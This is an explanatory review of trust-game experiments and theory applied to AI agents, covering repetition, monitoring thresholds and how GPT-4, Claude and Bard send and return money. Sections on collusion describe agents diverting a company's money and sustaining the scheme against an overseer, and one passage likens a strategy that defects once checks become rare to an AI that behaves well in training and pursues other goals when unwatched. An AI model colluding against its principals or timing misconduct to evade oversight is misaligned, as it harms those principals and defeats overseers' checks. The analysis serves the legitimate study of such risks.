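# Trust games between AI agents: cooperation, collusion and the effect of observation

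## The trust game and the kinds of observer

The trust game, also called the investment game, has two players. The investor has a sum of money and may send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the trustee then decides how much, if any, to send back. Economists have used the game since 1995 to measure how much people trust strangers and how trustworthy those strangers are.

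More recently, researchers have given the same game to AI agents, mostly large language models, which are programs that read and produce text. The model receives the rules in writing and answers with an amount. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such models could stand in for human subjects in social science. Other researchers are more interested in whether two agents will cooperate when they meet repeatedly, whether they will do so at someone else's expense, and whether they play differently when they think someone is watching. All of this work borrows its games and much of its vocabulary from experiments on people.

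### One round, played well and played badly

Suppose the investor has $10 and sends N dollars. The trustee receives 3N and returns R, which can be anything from 0 to 3N. The investor ends the round with 10 − N + R and the trustee with 3N − R.

In an honest round, the investor might send $6. The trustee receives $18 and returns half of it, so the investor finishes with $13 and the trustee with $9. In an exploitative round, the investor sends the same $6 and the trustee keeps all $18, which leaves the investor with $4. The payoffs total $22 in both rounds. The total is always 10 + 2N, where N is the amount the investor sends, so the trustee's choice affects only how the money is divided. The investor breaks even when the trustee returns exactly a third of what it receives.

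A trustee who cares only about money and will never meet the investor again returns nothing, whatever N was, because every dollar returned is a dollar lost. A selfish investor who foresees this expects to finish with 10 − N and therefore sends nothing. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is the only equilibrium in which the trustee's plan would be the best reply to every amount the investor could have sent. Both players could have done better, since they finish with $10 between them when they could have divided $30.

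The argument holds only if both players are selfish, the investor knows it, and the game ends after one round. Repeating the game can support more generous equilibria, but people depart from the prediction even when they play only once.

### What people do

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed the experiment to remove the usual reasons for trusting a stranger. Subjects played only once, so they could not build reputations, and they had no way to make contracts or threaten punishment. The design was also double-blind, which in this literature means that even the experimenter cannot tell who made which choice.

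Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015), in *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, repeated the experiment with a procedure that let the experimenters record every amount without being able to match it to a person. Investors and trustees sat in separate rooms. One at a time, each investor went to a private area, opened an envelope containing $10, left in it the amount they wished to send, and kept the rest along with a marked key. A participant acting as monitor carried the envelopes to a recorder in the hallway, who noted each amount and tripled it. The trustees then made their decisions in private, and the investors used their keys to collect the returned money from locked mailboxes.

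The results were far from the selfish equilibrium. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page in an online university handbook of experimental economics, 30 of the 32 investors sent something. The average amount sent was $5.16, and five investors sent all $10. Trustees varied far more. Of the 28 whose investors had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, while another twelve returned more than the investor had sent. On average, investors lost about 50 cents.

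Later experiments suggest that this result was not peculiar to the first sample. Investors typically send about half of what they have, and trustees return a little over a third of what they receive, so investors roughly break even. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) quotes the economist Colin Camerer as saying that a return to trust of around zero "seems fairly robust".

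The averages of half sent and a third returned are a useful but loose baseline, because results vary considerably between experiments. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that people sent less when the experimenter paid out at random instead of paying everyone, and that trustees returned less when the multiplier was lower. *Cultures of Kindness*, their earlier version of the analysis, covered 84 replications. It cites one experiment in which investors sent 31 per cent of their money on average and another in which they sent 76 per cent, and it attributes about 40 per cent of the variance in the amounts sent to differences in protocol. Anyone who says that a language model trusts "more than humans" should therefore specify which humans and which rules.

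### How the neighbouring games differ

Many studies of AI agents use other games, and their results do not translate directly into dollars sent and returned.

In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give and the other cannot send anything back. It measures generosity with no hope of a return, so comparing it with the trust game shows how much of the investor's apparent trust is generosity. Xie and colleagues cite a human study by the economist James Cox (2004) in which the experimenter tripled the gift in both games. People sent $6.0 on average when the recipient could return money and $3.6 when the recipient could not. On those figures, 60% of what the investor sends is generosity, and only the remaining $2.4 or so reflects an expectation of getting something back. The amount sent therefore overstates people's trust, and presumably that of any other player inclined to give money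 away.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $5 and the other earns nothing. A player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. When a player defects, the experimenter cannot tell whether the motive was greed or fear of being the only one to cooperate.

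In the trust game, the investor's role measures trust and the trustee's measures trustworthiness. An investor who sends nothing may be selfish or may expect to get nothing back. Such pessimism can't explain a trustee who returns nothing, because the money has already arrived and the investor can do no further harm in that round. Trust and trustworthiness do not appear to be the same trait. Across countries, Johnson and Mislin found that income inequality and ethnic diversity went with lower trustworthiness but had no significant relation to trust. An agent could score high on one and low on the other, and a single "cooperation rate" would hide the difference.

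Some experimenters simplify the trust game until it resembles the prisoner's dilemma. In one version that Xie and colleagues use, the investor either trusts the trustee or does not. If the investor refuses, both players get $10. If the investor trusts, each gets $15 when the trustee honours the trust, but the investor gets $8 and the trustee $22 when the trustee does not. This version is easy to run and score, but it can't distinguish an investor who would cautiously send $2 from one who would confidently send $10. Johnson and Mislin left such versions out of their analysis for that reason.

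In a public goods game, a group of players can contribute to a common pot. For example, four players might start with $10 each and pay any part of it into the pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. A dollar in the pot is worth $2 to the group but only 50 cents to the player who paid it in. If all four contribute everything, each finishes with $20; if one holds back, that player finishes with $25 and the others with $15. A contributor who resents this cannot withhold money from the free rider alone, since a smaller contribution reduces everyone's share of the pot. The game is therefore well suited to studying punishment but not how one agent treats another.

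### Who is watching

Experimenters say that play was "observed" under arrangements that give a player quite different reasons to behave.

Nearly every experiment includes the partner as an observer. In a single round, the partner's knowledge changes little because an investor who discovers a betrayal can do nothing about it. Over several rounds, that knowledge becomes a threat because a cheated investor can stop investing. People readily practise direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner treated them. *Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies with over 8,000 participants, found that the partner's rate of reciprocation influenced how people learned to trust far more than any other factor.

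Future partners matter when they can read a public record of what a player did to others. A trustee who cheats one investor may then lose the next, even though the two investors never meet. Rewarding or shunning someone for their treatment of third parties is called indirect reciprocity, and it depends on the record naming individuals. Berg and colleagues also tested a weaker "social history", which told new players only how the previous group as a whole had behaved. EconPort reports that the average amount sent hardly changed, from $5.16 to $5.36, while the investor's average result went from a loss of 50 cents to a gain of $1.10. The evidence that publicity helped is thin, because the difference in what trustees paid back was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Jiang and colleagues later ran five successive groups in each of two cities, and gave every group after the first a report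 on its predecessor. In Montreal the share that trustees returned rose from about 24 to 41 per cent. In Irvine, California, both sending and returning fell over the second and third groups and only partly recovered. Each group had only nine pairs, so neither trend deserves much weight. Jiang and colleagues guess, plausibly, that Irvine trustees who read that their predecessors had kept the money may have concluded that keeping it was normal.

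An overseer stands outside the game and may or may not have the power to change its payoffs. In the round where the trustee receives $18, suppose an overseer fines the trustee $10 for returning less than a third. Keeping everything then yields $8 and returning $6 yields $12, so even a selfish trustee does better by returning the $6. An overseer who only watches leaves the payoffs unchanged, so a purely selfish player should ignore the overseer. If play changes anyway, the player may care about looking decent, may be following a habit learned where watchers did have power, or may not believe that this overseer has none. If experimenters tell an agent "your moves are monitored" without saying what the monitor can do, their experiment does not separate the two kinds of overseer.

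Human studies of penalties are of limited help with this. Balliet and Van Lange reviewed 83 studies of punishment in public goods games, with 7,361 participants in 18 societies, and found that punishment promoted cooperation more strongly where people trusted one another more. In the experiments that began this line of work, the punishers were fellow players, who had money at stake and may have been angry. An outside overseer need not have money at stake or be angry.

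The last observer is the experimenter, whom people tend to forget because the experimenter is always there. The envelopes and mailboxes used in 1995 were meant to hide each subject's choice from the experimenter. A subject who thinks the researcher can see the choice may send money to look generous, and the researcher would then mistake this for trust. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin give this worry some support by citing earlier work in which people playing the dictator game behaved more selfishly under double-blind conditions. In the trust game itself, they report no significant effect of the double-blind protocol. That is mildly reassuring about the human baseline, but the studies compared differed in many other ways, so the comparison could miss a modest effect.

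The larger analysis found that people sent less when their counterpart was simulated, an effect absent from the earlier version. Experimenters in such studies generally told participants that the counterpart was real, but many never checked whether participants believed it, so some may have suspected the deception.

A language model's choices are harder to hide from the experimenter than a person's, because the experimenter reads everything the model writes. The model's training data may well include descriptions of the trust game, too. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether stated or not, evaluation awareness. A model with that awareness has an observer in mind even in a condition labelled "private".

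### When cooperation is collusion

Two players who trust each other do better together than apart. Whether that is welcome depends on where the extra money comes from. A definition by Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) builds on this, and Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, restate it for their experiments on agents that accept secret advantages. Write π for the way all the agents play to begin with, π′ for the way they play once a group C coordinates, and U for an agent's expected payoff. The group colludes when

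U^j(π′) > U^j(π) for every agent j in C, and U^i(π′) < U^i(π) for every agent i outside C.

The condition is that every member gains and every outsider loses. It does not require secrecy, messages or bad intentions, so it can apply to agents that never communicated or formed a plan. This makes it convenient for language models, whose intentions are hard to establish.

Whether behaviour counts as collusion under this definition can depend on the choice of baseline π. The definition is also too strict if taken literally. A cartel that raises prices hurts its customers but may well help a rival firm outside the cartel, and that one benefit would be enough to stop the cartel from counting as collusion. It is better to read the definition more loosely, so that collusion means cooperation that benefits the agents at the expense of some third party, such as a customer or the person who set the task.

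The moves in a trust game may not show whether the players are cooperating or colluding. An investor sends all $10, the trustee receives $30, and the trustee returns $15. Compared with sending nothing, the investor is $5 better off and the trustee $15 better off. In the laboratory, the additional $20 comes from a research budget, and the result counts as cooperation. If the players are instead purchasing agents for a company, and the $20 comes out of the company's account without its consent, the company has lost $20 and the agents have colluded. The agents rely on each other just as much in both cases, and a log of their moves would look the same. An observer therefore has to know who paid the $20 to tell the two cases apart.

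## What game theory predicts about repetition and monitoring

A selfish trustee may behave honestly in a repeated game, because it can lose future investments by cheating now. This incentive exists only while future investments are still possible.

Suppose both players know that they will play exactly five rounds. In the fifth, the trustee has no future rounds to gain from, so it keeps whatever it receives, and the investor therefore sends nothing. In the fourth, both players know that the fifth will go this way whatever they do, so the trustee again has no reason to return anything and the investor again sends nothing. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. It gives the same result for 500 rounds, although each player then has to be very sure that the other will follow the argument all the way.

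### How patient the trustee must be

Experimenters avoid a known last round by ending the game at random. Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011), in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, had their subjects roll a ten-sided die after every round and stopped the game on an 8 or a 9. Each round therefore had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and the game lasted five rounds on average. For a player who doesn't mind when the money arrives, that chance acts as the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the player values the next round relative to the present one.

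Suppose the investor sends $10 in every round, the trustee returns r of the $30 it receives, and the investor stops for good after a short return. An honest trustee keeps 30 − r per round, and the whole stream is worth

(30 − r)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (30 − r)/(1 − δ).

A trustee who keeps everything gets $30 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays when (30 − r)/(1 − δ) is at least 30, which simplifies to

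δ ≥ r/30.

The discount factor δ must be at least one half for an even split (r = 15), one third if the trustee returns only $10 and the investor breaks even, and two thirds for a return of $20. The minimum rises with the return because the trustee has more to gain by cheating and less to lose afterwards. Wolitzky's survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022) gives the general rule that the one-time gain from cheating must not exceed δ/(1 − δ) times the loss in each later round. Here the gain is r and the loss per round is 30 − r, so δ must again be at least r/30.

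The investor can't make a harsher threat, since this one already leaves the trustee with nothing. So if δ is below r/30, no other punishment will sustain the arrangement either. The threat is also credible, because once the investor expects nothing back and the trustee expects to receive nothing, neither gains by behaving differently.

Only the trustee's patience matters for this condition, because an investor who is sure of getting $15 back gains by sending $10 in any round. In the prisoner's dilemma both players gain by cheating, so both must be patient. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2010) covers players who do not know how patient their partner is. Such a player must be patient enough itself and confident enough that its partner will cooperate.

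In the trust game, the investor faces this uncertainty. Suppose the trustee is honest with probability s and otherwise keeps everything at the first chance. Sending $10 then gains the investor $5 a round if the trustee is honest and loses $10 once if not, so this is worthwhile when 5s/(1 − δ) ≥ 10(1 − s). In a single round, the investor needs to be at least two-thirds confident that the trustee is honest. With the 80 per cent chance of continuing that Duffy and colleagues used, about 29 per cent confidence is enough. An investor can therefore sensibly trust a partner who will probably cheat, provided the investor can stop after finding out.

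### When the investor can miss a breach

So far the investor has seen every short return. In many exchanges that is unrealistic: a buyer may not be able to tell whether the goods are fake. Suppose the investor notices a breach with probability q, and a breach that escapes notice at the time stays hidden. With r = 15, write V = 15/(1 − δ) for the value of staying honest. A trustee who cheats once gets $30 now and still has a chance of 1 − q of carrying on as before, so honesty pays when

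V ≥ 30 + δ(1 − q)V, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

If the investor notices every breach, the trustee's discount factor must be at least one half, as before. That minimum rises to two thirds if the investor notices only half of them, and to about 0.91 if the investor notices one in ten.

False alarms can make cooperation unsustainable. If the investor also mistakes an honest return for a breach with probability f, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f). With q = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the minimum δ is 0.77. With f = 0.25, no discount factor below 1 is high enough, even though a breach is still twice as likely as an honest return to trigger punishment. The trustee has little incentive to be honest because even an honest trustee expects to lose the relationship soon.

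An investor can also use the formula for q to decide how often to check when each check costs money. Solving for q gives q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. If the trustee's discount factor is 0.9, checking one round in nine is enough, as long as the trustee can't predict which rounds will be checked.

Duffy and colleagues model a trust game in which investors can buy a trustee's record. If every trustee were honest, no investor would pay for the record, but if no investor paid, trustees would cheat. In their equilibrium, some investors buy the record and some trustees cheat. Only about a quarter of investors bought it in their experiment, yet trust and reciprocation were significantly higher than when no record existed, perhaps because trustees did not know who had looked.

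### Trust as less checking

Perret, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define an agent's trust in a partner as the extent to which it stops monitoring what the partner does. They object that researchers who measure trust by how much a player cooperates confuse a cause with its effect. Under their definition, an investor who sends $10 every time but audits every return is cooperating without trusting. Researchers can apply the definition to a person or a language model without knowing what goes on inside either.

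Perret and colleagues' model uses the prisoner's dilemma and two related games, each repeated for 50 rounds on average. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1 per round, and in much of the analysis, checking what the partner did subtracts 0.25. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, so a player using it has to check every round. The model adds a trusting strategy that starts the same way. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, the player cooperates every round and checks in only a quarter of them. If a check reveals a defection, the player goes back to tit-for-tat for good.

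Over 50 rounds of mutual cooperation, checking reduces tit-for-tat's payoff by 12.5, to 37.5. It reduces the trusting strategy's payoff by only about 3.7, to about 46.3. A partner could try to exploit the trusting strategy by cooperating until checks become rare and then defecting. Perret and colleagues include that strategy too. Against the trusting strategy, it defects for about four rounds on average before a check exposes it, and it earns at most about 10 over the whole game. The exploiter does badly because it loses what would have been a long cooperative relationship. It would have come out ahead if the game had ended soon after checks became rare.

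Perret and colleagues then let a simulated population of 100 players copy whichever strategies earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy was the most common at intermediate checking costs, and adding the trust-based strategies raised cooperation at every cost they tried. In the stag hunt, where a player does best by cooperating if the partner does, those strategies made little difference unless players sometimes made mistakes. Trusting players coped with mistakes better because they didn't notice every one, whereas one mistake between two tit-for-tat players starts a run of retaliation. However, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when the trusting players checked only 4 per cent of the time.

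Perret and colleagues liken the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well in training and pursues other goals once its developers stop watching closely. The comparison is reasonable, but their simulations do not show how much checking is enough for a developer. They fixed the checking rate and the trust threshold in advance, and a real system might wait much longer than three rounds before defecting. For future work, they suggest fitting the model to experiments on controlling AI systems.

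### Strangers and public records

The investor's threat works because the same two players keep meeting. If the trustee faces a new investor in every round, another player has to punish any betrayal, and that player needs to know about it.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, work out when this is possible in a donation game, before they test language models on it. In each round, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The two then swap roles and move on to new partners, and no pair ever meets twice, so direct reciprocity is impossible. Zhu and colleagues look for subgame-perfect equilibria, which are equilibria in which every threat would be worth carrying out. They state four propositions:

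- With a known last round, everyone always defects, even if everyone can see every move.
- In an endless game where only the donor and the recipient see the donor's choice, everyone again always defects.
- In an endless game where everyone sees every move, players can sustain cooperation if δ ≥ c/b.
- The same threshold applies if only the recipient sees the donor's choice but then broadcasts a message about it to everyone.

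The known ending defeats cooperation by backward induction, as in the trust game. The threshold c/b comes from comparing two streams of payoffs. A donor who gives pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. This is worth

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²).

A donor who refuses gets nothing from then on, because future donors know about the refusal and refuse in turn. Giving is at least as good as refusing when δ ≥ c/b, where δ is the discount factor, c is the cost to the donor and b is the benefit to the recipient. If it costs $2 to give someone $5, δ must be at least 0.4.

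The result for private choices is narrow because its proof assumes that no pair meets twice, which in an endless game requires an endless supply of partners, and that other players react only to public information. In a fixed group, a cheated player can start cheating others, who cheat others in turn, until the cheating reaches the player who began it. Wolitzky recounts the economist Kandori's proof that fear of such contagion can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma among anonymous strangers, if they are patient enough for the size of the group.

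Xie and Lee (2012), in *Social norms and trust among strangers*, extended the argument to the trust game, where it works only with rather special payoffs. Suppose one of n trustees has started to cheat. An investor who has met that trustee must then refuse to invest with anyone, even though the other n − 1 are still honest. If the investor can either keep $10 or invest it and expect $15 from an honest trustee, refusing is worthwhile only if 10 ≥ 15(n − 1)/n, which fails with four or more trustees.

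Duffy and colleagues tested the contagion argument in groups of three investors and three trustees, with payoffs for which the argument holds. Without any record of past play, rates of trust and reciprocation averaged only about one third. They were about the same when the game had a known length of five rounds, although in theory the difference between open-ended and finite play is decisive.

Showing investors a trustee's full history significantly raised both trust and reciprocation. In theory, a full history supports the same equilibrium as a fixed pair, provided δ is at least r/30, the share returned. If the record contains only the trustee's latest move, a patient trustee that cheats can restore its reputation by behaving well for one round, and the equilibrium holds only when δ exactly equals that share.

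Gossip is a less reliable basis for cooperation than a complete record, even though Zhu and colleagues find the same threshold for both. In their equilibrium, recipients report truthfully but would do equally well by lying, so any small incentive to lie would make them lie. Wolitzky describes such an incentive on eBay, where buyers and sellers used to rate each other and sellers retaliated against bad ratings. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers, probably for this reason.

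The proof for gossip also omits a case. Under the strategy, a donor with a clean record refuses to help a known defector. An honest recipient then reports the refusal as a defection, and the donor loses its clean record. A patient donor would rather give up c and keep its record clean, so it doesn't punish the defector. The natural fix is for messages to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones, which is possible in open-ended language but not with a bare "defect". The trust game avoids this problem when only trustees have records, because an investor's refusal to invest isn't recorded.

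Cooperation is harder to sustain when players control their own records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies randomly matched players who choose which signals about their past to disclose. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who expect to stay in the game long enough almost always defect, whereas a longer future makes cooperation easier when the public record is complete.

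Even with patient players and a perfect record, universal defection remains an equilibrium. If nobody rewards a good reputation, a lone donor loses c and gets nothing for it. In the trust game, an investor who expects nothing back sends nothing, and a trustee who expects no further investment keeps whatever it receives. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) notes that repeating the no-trust outcome is also always an equilibrium in its repeated trust game. The thresholds therefore show where cooperation is possible, not whether it will happen. The theory is consistent with two agents never cooperating in an open-ended game, but not with two agents who care only about their own payoffs cooperating right up to a last round that both knew about.

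### Moves that nobody sees

In standard game theory, the order of moves makes no difference if neither player can see what the other did. Camerer suggested that the order might still affect how people play, since knowing that someone has already moved can feel much like having seen the move. Researchers call this idea virtual observability.

*Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) uses a modified trust game. Each player starts with 4 units. The investor chooses an investment I and the trustee a return R, both from 0 to 4, without seeing the other's choice. If R is at least as large as I, the investor finishes with 4 − I + 2R and the trustee with 4 + 3I − 2R. If R is smaller, both finish with 2. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0.

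Now suppose the investor moves first and acts as if the trustee could see the choice. A trustee who saw an investment of 4 would do best to match it, since both would then finish with 8 instead of 2. The investor should therefore invest everything. If the trustee moves first, the same reasoning leads the trustee to return nothing, because an investor who could see the return would do best to invest nothing, whatever the return was. If players reason by virtual observability, investments should be much higher when the investor moves first.

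The order of moves made little difference in the trust game. Among 108 participants, investments averaged 1.94 units when the investor moved first and 1.98 when the trustee did. Returns, which participants chose on a doubled scale from 0 to 8, averaged 5.52 and 5.37. In the traveler's dilemma, another game in the same experiment, two players each claim a sum and the lower claimant earns a bonus. First movers in that game claimed less than second movers. Capra and colleagues suspect that concern for fairness masked any such effect in the trust game. For people playing the trust game, knowing that a partner has moved seems a poor substitute for seeing the move, though the experiment used single rounds without feedback and could have missed a small effect.

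### What this means for collusion

Colluders also have to trust each other, usually without an enforceable contract. In the earlier example of two purchasing agents who pass the company's money between them, the agent in the trustee's position could keep all $30. The prospect of further rounds stops it from doing so, under the same conditions as before.

A record that the agents can read therefore helps them collude. Suppose the trustee's discount factor is 0.6 and its partner notices only half of all breaches. The scheme needs a discount factor of at least two thirds, so it fails. If the company adds a log that shows both agents every breach, the threshold drops to one half and the scheme becomes viable. Colluders can sometimes make up for a missing log by reporting to each other. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) draws on a theorem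 by Kandori and Matsushima, which gives conditions under which players who each see only their own signals can sustain cooperation by communicating. The paper applies the theorem to firms that share security information for good reasons, but it would apply equally to a cartel.

An overseer can change the sums. If it detects a collusive act with probability p and imposes a fine F, an agent who would gain g from the act expects g − pF. The overseer deters the agent when

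pF > g.

In the earlier example, the investor gained $5 from the scheme and the trustee gained $15. An overseer who catches one act in four must threaten the investor with a fine of more than $20, or the trustee with a fine of more than $60. Deterring either is enough, since the scheme needs both. If the agents respond by splitting the gain evenly, at $10 each, the overseer needs a fine of more than $40 to deter either one. The fine must be larger still when the overseer can check fewer agents. An overseer who can check only 5 of 100 agents at random has p = 0.05 and needs a fine of more than 20 times the gain.

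An overseer can also break up collusion without fines, by separating the two agents whenever it detects them. If this happens with probability p each round, the agents are less likely to interact again, and the trustee's effective discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − p). With δ = 0.6 and p = 0.2, this is 0.48, just below the 0.5 needed to sustain an equal split even if the agents see everything. The trustee then does better by cheating its partner, so the scheme collapses.

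The punisher does not need an official position. Shichijo (2019), in *Third person enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma game*, analyses two players who play a single prisoner's dilemma, after which a third player plays repeatedly with both of them. The prospect of punishment by the third player can make the first two cooperate.

People also seem to act as if consequences from outside the experiment still apply. Wolitzky describes a study in Kampala in which anonymous players in the dictator game treated their own ethnic group and others alike. When the recipient could see who they were, players gave substantially more to members of their own group. The researchers treated being seen as a proxy for situations outside the laboratory, where others could punish the player later.

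If an overseer can only watch, F is zero, so selfish players who know this have the same equilibria as before. The theory therefore predicts no change in a single trust game or one with a known last round. In an open-ended game, behavior could still change, because both cooperation and defection can be equilibria. Selfish players might take the announcement of an overseer as a cue that their partner will now cooperate, and switch from one equilibrium to the other even though they don't care about the overseer.

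## How much language models send and return

A selfish investor who plays the trust game once sends nothing. Language models usually send something, even when no observer is mentioned. It is less clear whether they do so for the same reasons as people, or whether the amounts measure trust.

### The claim that GPT-4 trusts like a person

Xie and colleagues tested whether language models can stand in for human subjects by having each model play the investor as 53 different characters. GPT-4 wrote a short biography for each character, with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. The model being tested started with $10 as each character and wrote out the character's beliefs, desires and intentions as the reasoning behind the amount it sent. The models, which are now old, included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several sizes of the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna.

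Most of the models stayed within the $10 limit, and most of the amounts they sent were positive. GPT-4 sent $6.9 on average, compared with $6.0 for people. Xie and colleagues then changed the game to test whether the same considerations affected GPT-4 and human players.

In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot return any money, GPT-4 still sent $6.3. The prospect of a return added only $0.6 to what it sent as an investor, compared with $2.4 for people. Generosity therefore accounts for about 91 per cent of what GPT-4 sent as an investor, compared with 60 per cent for people.

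In the yes-or-no version of the trust game, the investor knew the probability p that the trustee would honour its trust. Refusing pays $10, while trusting pays $15 if the trustee honours the trust and $8 if it doesn't, so an investor who cares only about average winnings should trust when p is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. GPT-4 trusted more often as p rose, and its rates were the closest to people's of any model. But any player who wants money will trust more often as p rises, so the rise alone is weak evidence that GPT-4 behaves like people.

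The last comparison kept the odds at 46 per cent and changed only whether another person or chance decided the outcome. People took the risk 54 per cent of the time when it depended on another person and 29 per cent of the time when it depended on chance. GPT-4 took it 72 and 21 per cent of the time, respectively.

Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 shows "high behavioral alignment" with humans in its trust. Each effect did run in the same direction in GPT-4 as in people, which was often not true of smaller models. Llama2-13b, for example, did not send more when it could get something back. But the effects in GPT-4 differed in size from those in people. The chance of a return affected GPT-4 about a quarter as much as it affected people, and the involvement of another person affected it about twice as much.

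The biographies may also explain part of GPT-4's trust. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4 sent about half of what it had when it played without a character, and 73 per cent when told to play an unselfish person. The second figure is close to the median of 70 per cent in Xie and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 wrote its own biographies and may have made the characters unusually kind. This is only a plausible guess, because the two experiments also differed in their stakes and in how the researchers accessed the model.

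### Sending like people, returning unlike them

Ou and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini) through their public chat windows between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points. The investor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the trustee could return any number of the points it then held, including its original 12. The researchers compared the chatbots with 82 women who had played the same games in an earlier experiment on testosterone.

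In a single round, all three chatbots sent about half their points, as did the women. As trustees, the chatbots returned between 23 and 32 per cent of their holdings, compared with an average of 17 per cent for the women. Those holdings include the trustee's own 12 points. After an investment of 8 points, the trustee holds 36, so the investor breaks even if the trustee returns 22 per cent. The investor would lose about 2 points at the women's average rate and gain between 0.3 and 3.5 points at the chatbots' rates.

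Not every chatbot was more trustworthy than people, though. In the first round of a six-round game, ChatGPT-4 returned 51 per cent and the women returned 34 per cent, while Claude and Bard returned only 17 to 21 per cent.

Ou and colleagues also told the chatbots to play a selfish or an unselfish person. The role changed the amounts 2 to 2.5 times as much as the choice of chatbot did. In the single round, Claude sent 20 per cent as a selfish investor and 87 per cent as an unselfish one. ChatGPT-4 sent 23 and 73 per cent, and Bard sent 49 and 66 per cent.

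The trustee's role is the better test of whether a chatbot can act selfishly, because a selfish investor may still send money if it expects a profit. In the single round, Claude returned nothing when told to be a selfish trustee, but ChatGPT-4 returned 7 per cent and Bard 17 per cent, the same share the women returned without any instruction. Claude's behaviour as a selfish investor is harder to understand, because it sent 66 per cent in the first of six rounds but only 18 per cent when a die roll could end the game early, even though most such games would still have lasted several rounds.

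In each query, Ou and colleagues had the chatbot play both sides of 30 single-round games, or of five longer ones. This is a reason for caution, because the chatbot may have been producing a plausible-looking set of results instead of deciding what to do each time.

### Little response to the partner

Ou and colleagues also measured how strongly the investor reacted to the previous return and the trustee to the current investment. The table shows the change in a player's share, in percentage points, when the partner's share is 10 points higher. The chatbots in the table played without an assigned character.

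| Player | Investor, six rounds | Investor, random ending | Trustee, six rounds | Trustee, random ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +14.3 | not played | +3.2 | not played |
| ChatGPT-4 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −2.3 | −1.4 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Bard | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −1.5 |

The women sent much more after good returns. The chatbots barely reacted, and Bard's small reactions went in opposite directions in the two versions of the game. Ou and colleagues describe the chatbots' occasional signs of adapting as probably random. That seems right for Bard, but Claude's investor sent less after a better return in both versions and with every character it played, which looks more like a consistent fault than chance. Playing a character helped ChatGPT-4 somewhat. As an unselfish trustee in the game with a random ending, it returned 2.8 points more for each extra 10 points invested,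 close to the women's figure.

Xie and colleagues had reported more encouraging results from 16 pairs of GPT-4 agents playing repeatedly. They looked for three patterns common in human play: the trustee returns more than the investor sent, the share returned stays about the same from round to round, and the amounts do not fluctuate much. The first two appeared in 87.5 per cent of the GPT-4 pairs and the third in all of them, whereas GPT-3.5 showed each pattern in 44 to 63 per cent. But an investor who sends $5 every round and a trustee who returns $7 every round would show all three patterns without responding to each other. GPT-4 could therefore match the human patterns without the reaction that Ou and colleagues were looking for.

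An investor that sends the same amount regardless of what it gets back is easy to exploit, because a selfish trustee should keep everything, no matter how many rounds remain.

### What a model expects a trustee to return

Neither experiment shows directly what return a model expects before it has seen any play. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured this expectation, or prior, in 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. They used a procedure called iterated in-context learning, in which a model's own predictions generate the examples it sees next:

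1. A program shows the model five past exchanges in which investors sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, so that the trustees received $75 in all. At the start, the program makes up the returns using a rate chosen by the researchers, such as 90 per cent.
2. The model predicts what fraction of 100 tokens a new trustee would return.
3. The program makes up five new exchanges with the same investments, in which each dollar received has that predicted chance of going back.
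4. The model sees only the new exchanges and predicts again, and the cycle runs 30 times.

The procedure works because each prediction mixes the evidence with what the model already believed. Suppose the model expects a return share m and gives that belief the same weight as n dollars of evidence. If it sees trustees return a share r of $75, and it updates by Bayes' rule, its new estimate is

(nm + 75r)/(n + 75).

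On average, each cycle therefore multiplies the distance between the estimate and m by 75/(n + 75). The human return shares in Johnson and Mislin's analysis have a mean of 0.372 and a standard deviation of 0.114, which corresponds to an n of about 17. Starting from 0.9, a model with that prior would on average predict 0.80 after one cycle, 0.44 after ten and 0.38 after twenty, when the starting point has little effect. Yan and colleagues ran each model 30 times from each of nine starting rates, and the predictions typically settled within 20 cycles.

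This argument concerns the average prediction. The spread of predictions matches the prior only if the model answers by drawing at random from its beliefs. If it gives its best estimate, the predictions are closer together, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 instead of 0.114 in the example. The prompt asks for a single prediction, so the averages are more reliable than the shapes of the distributions.

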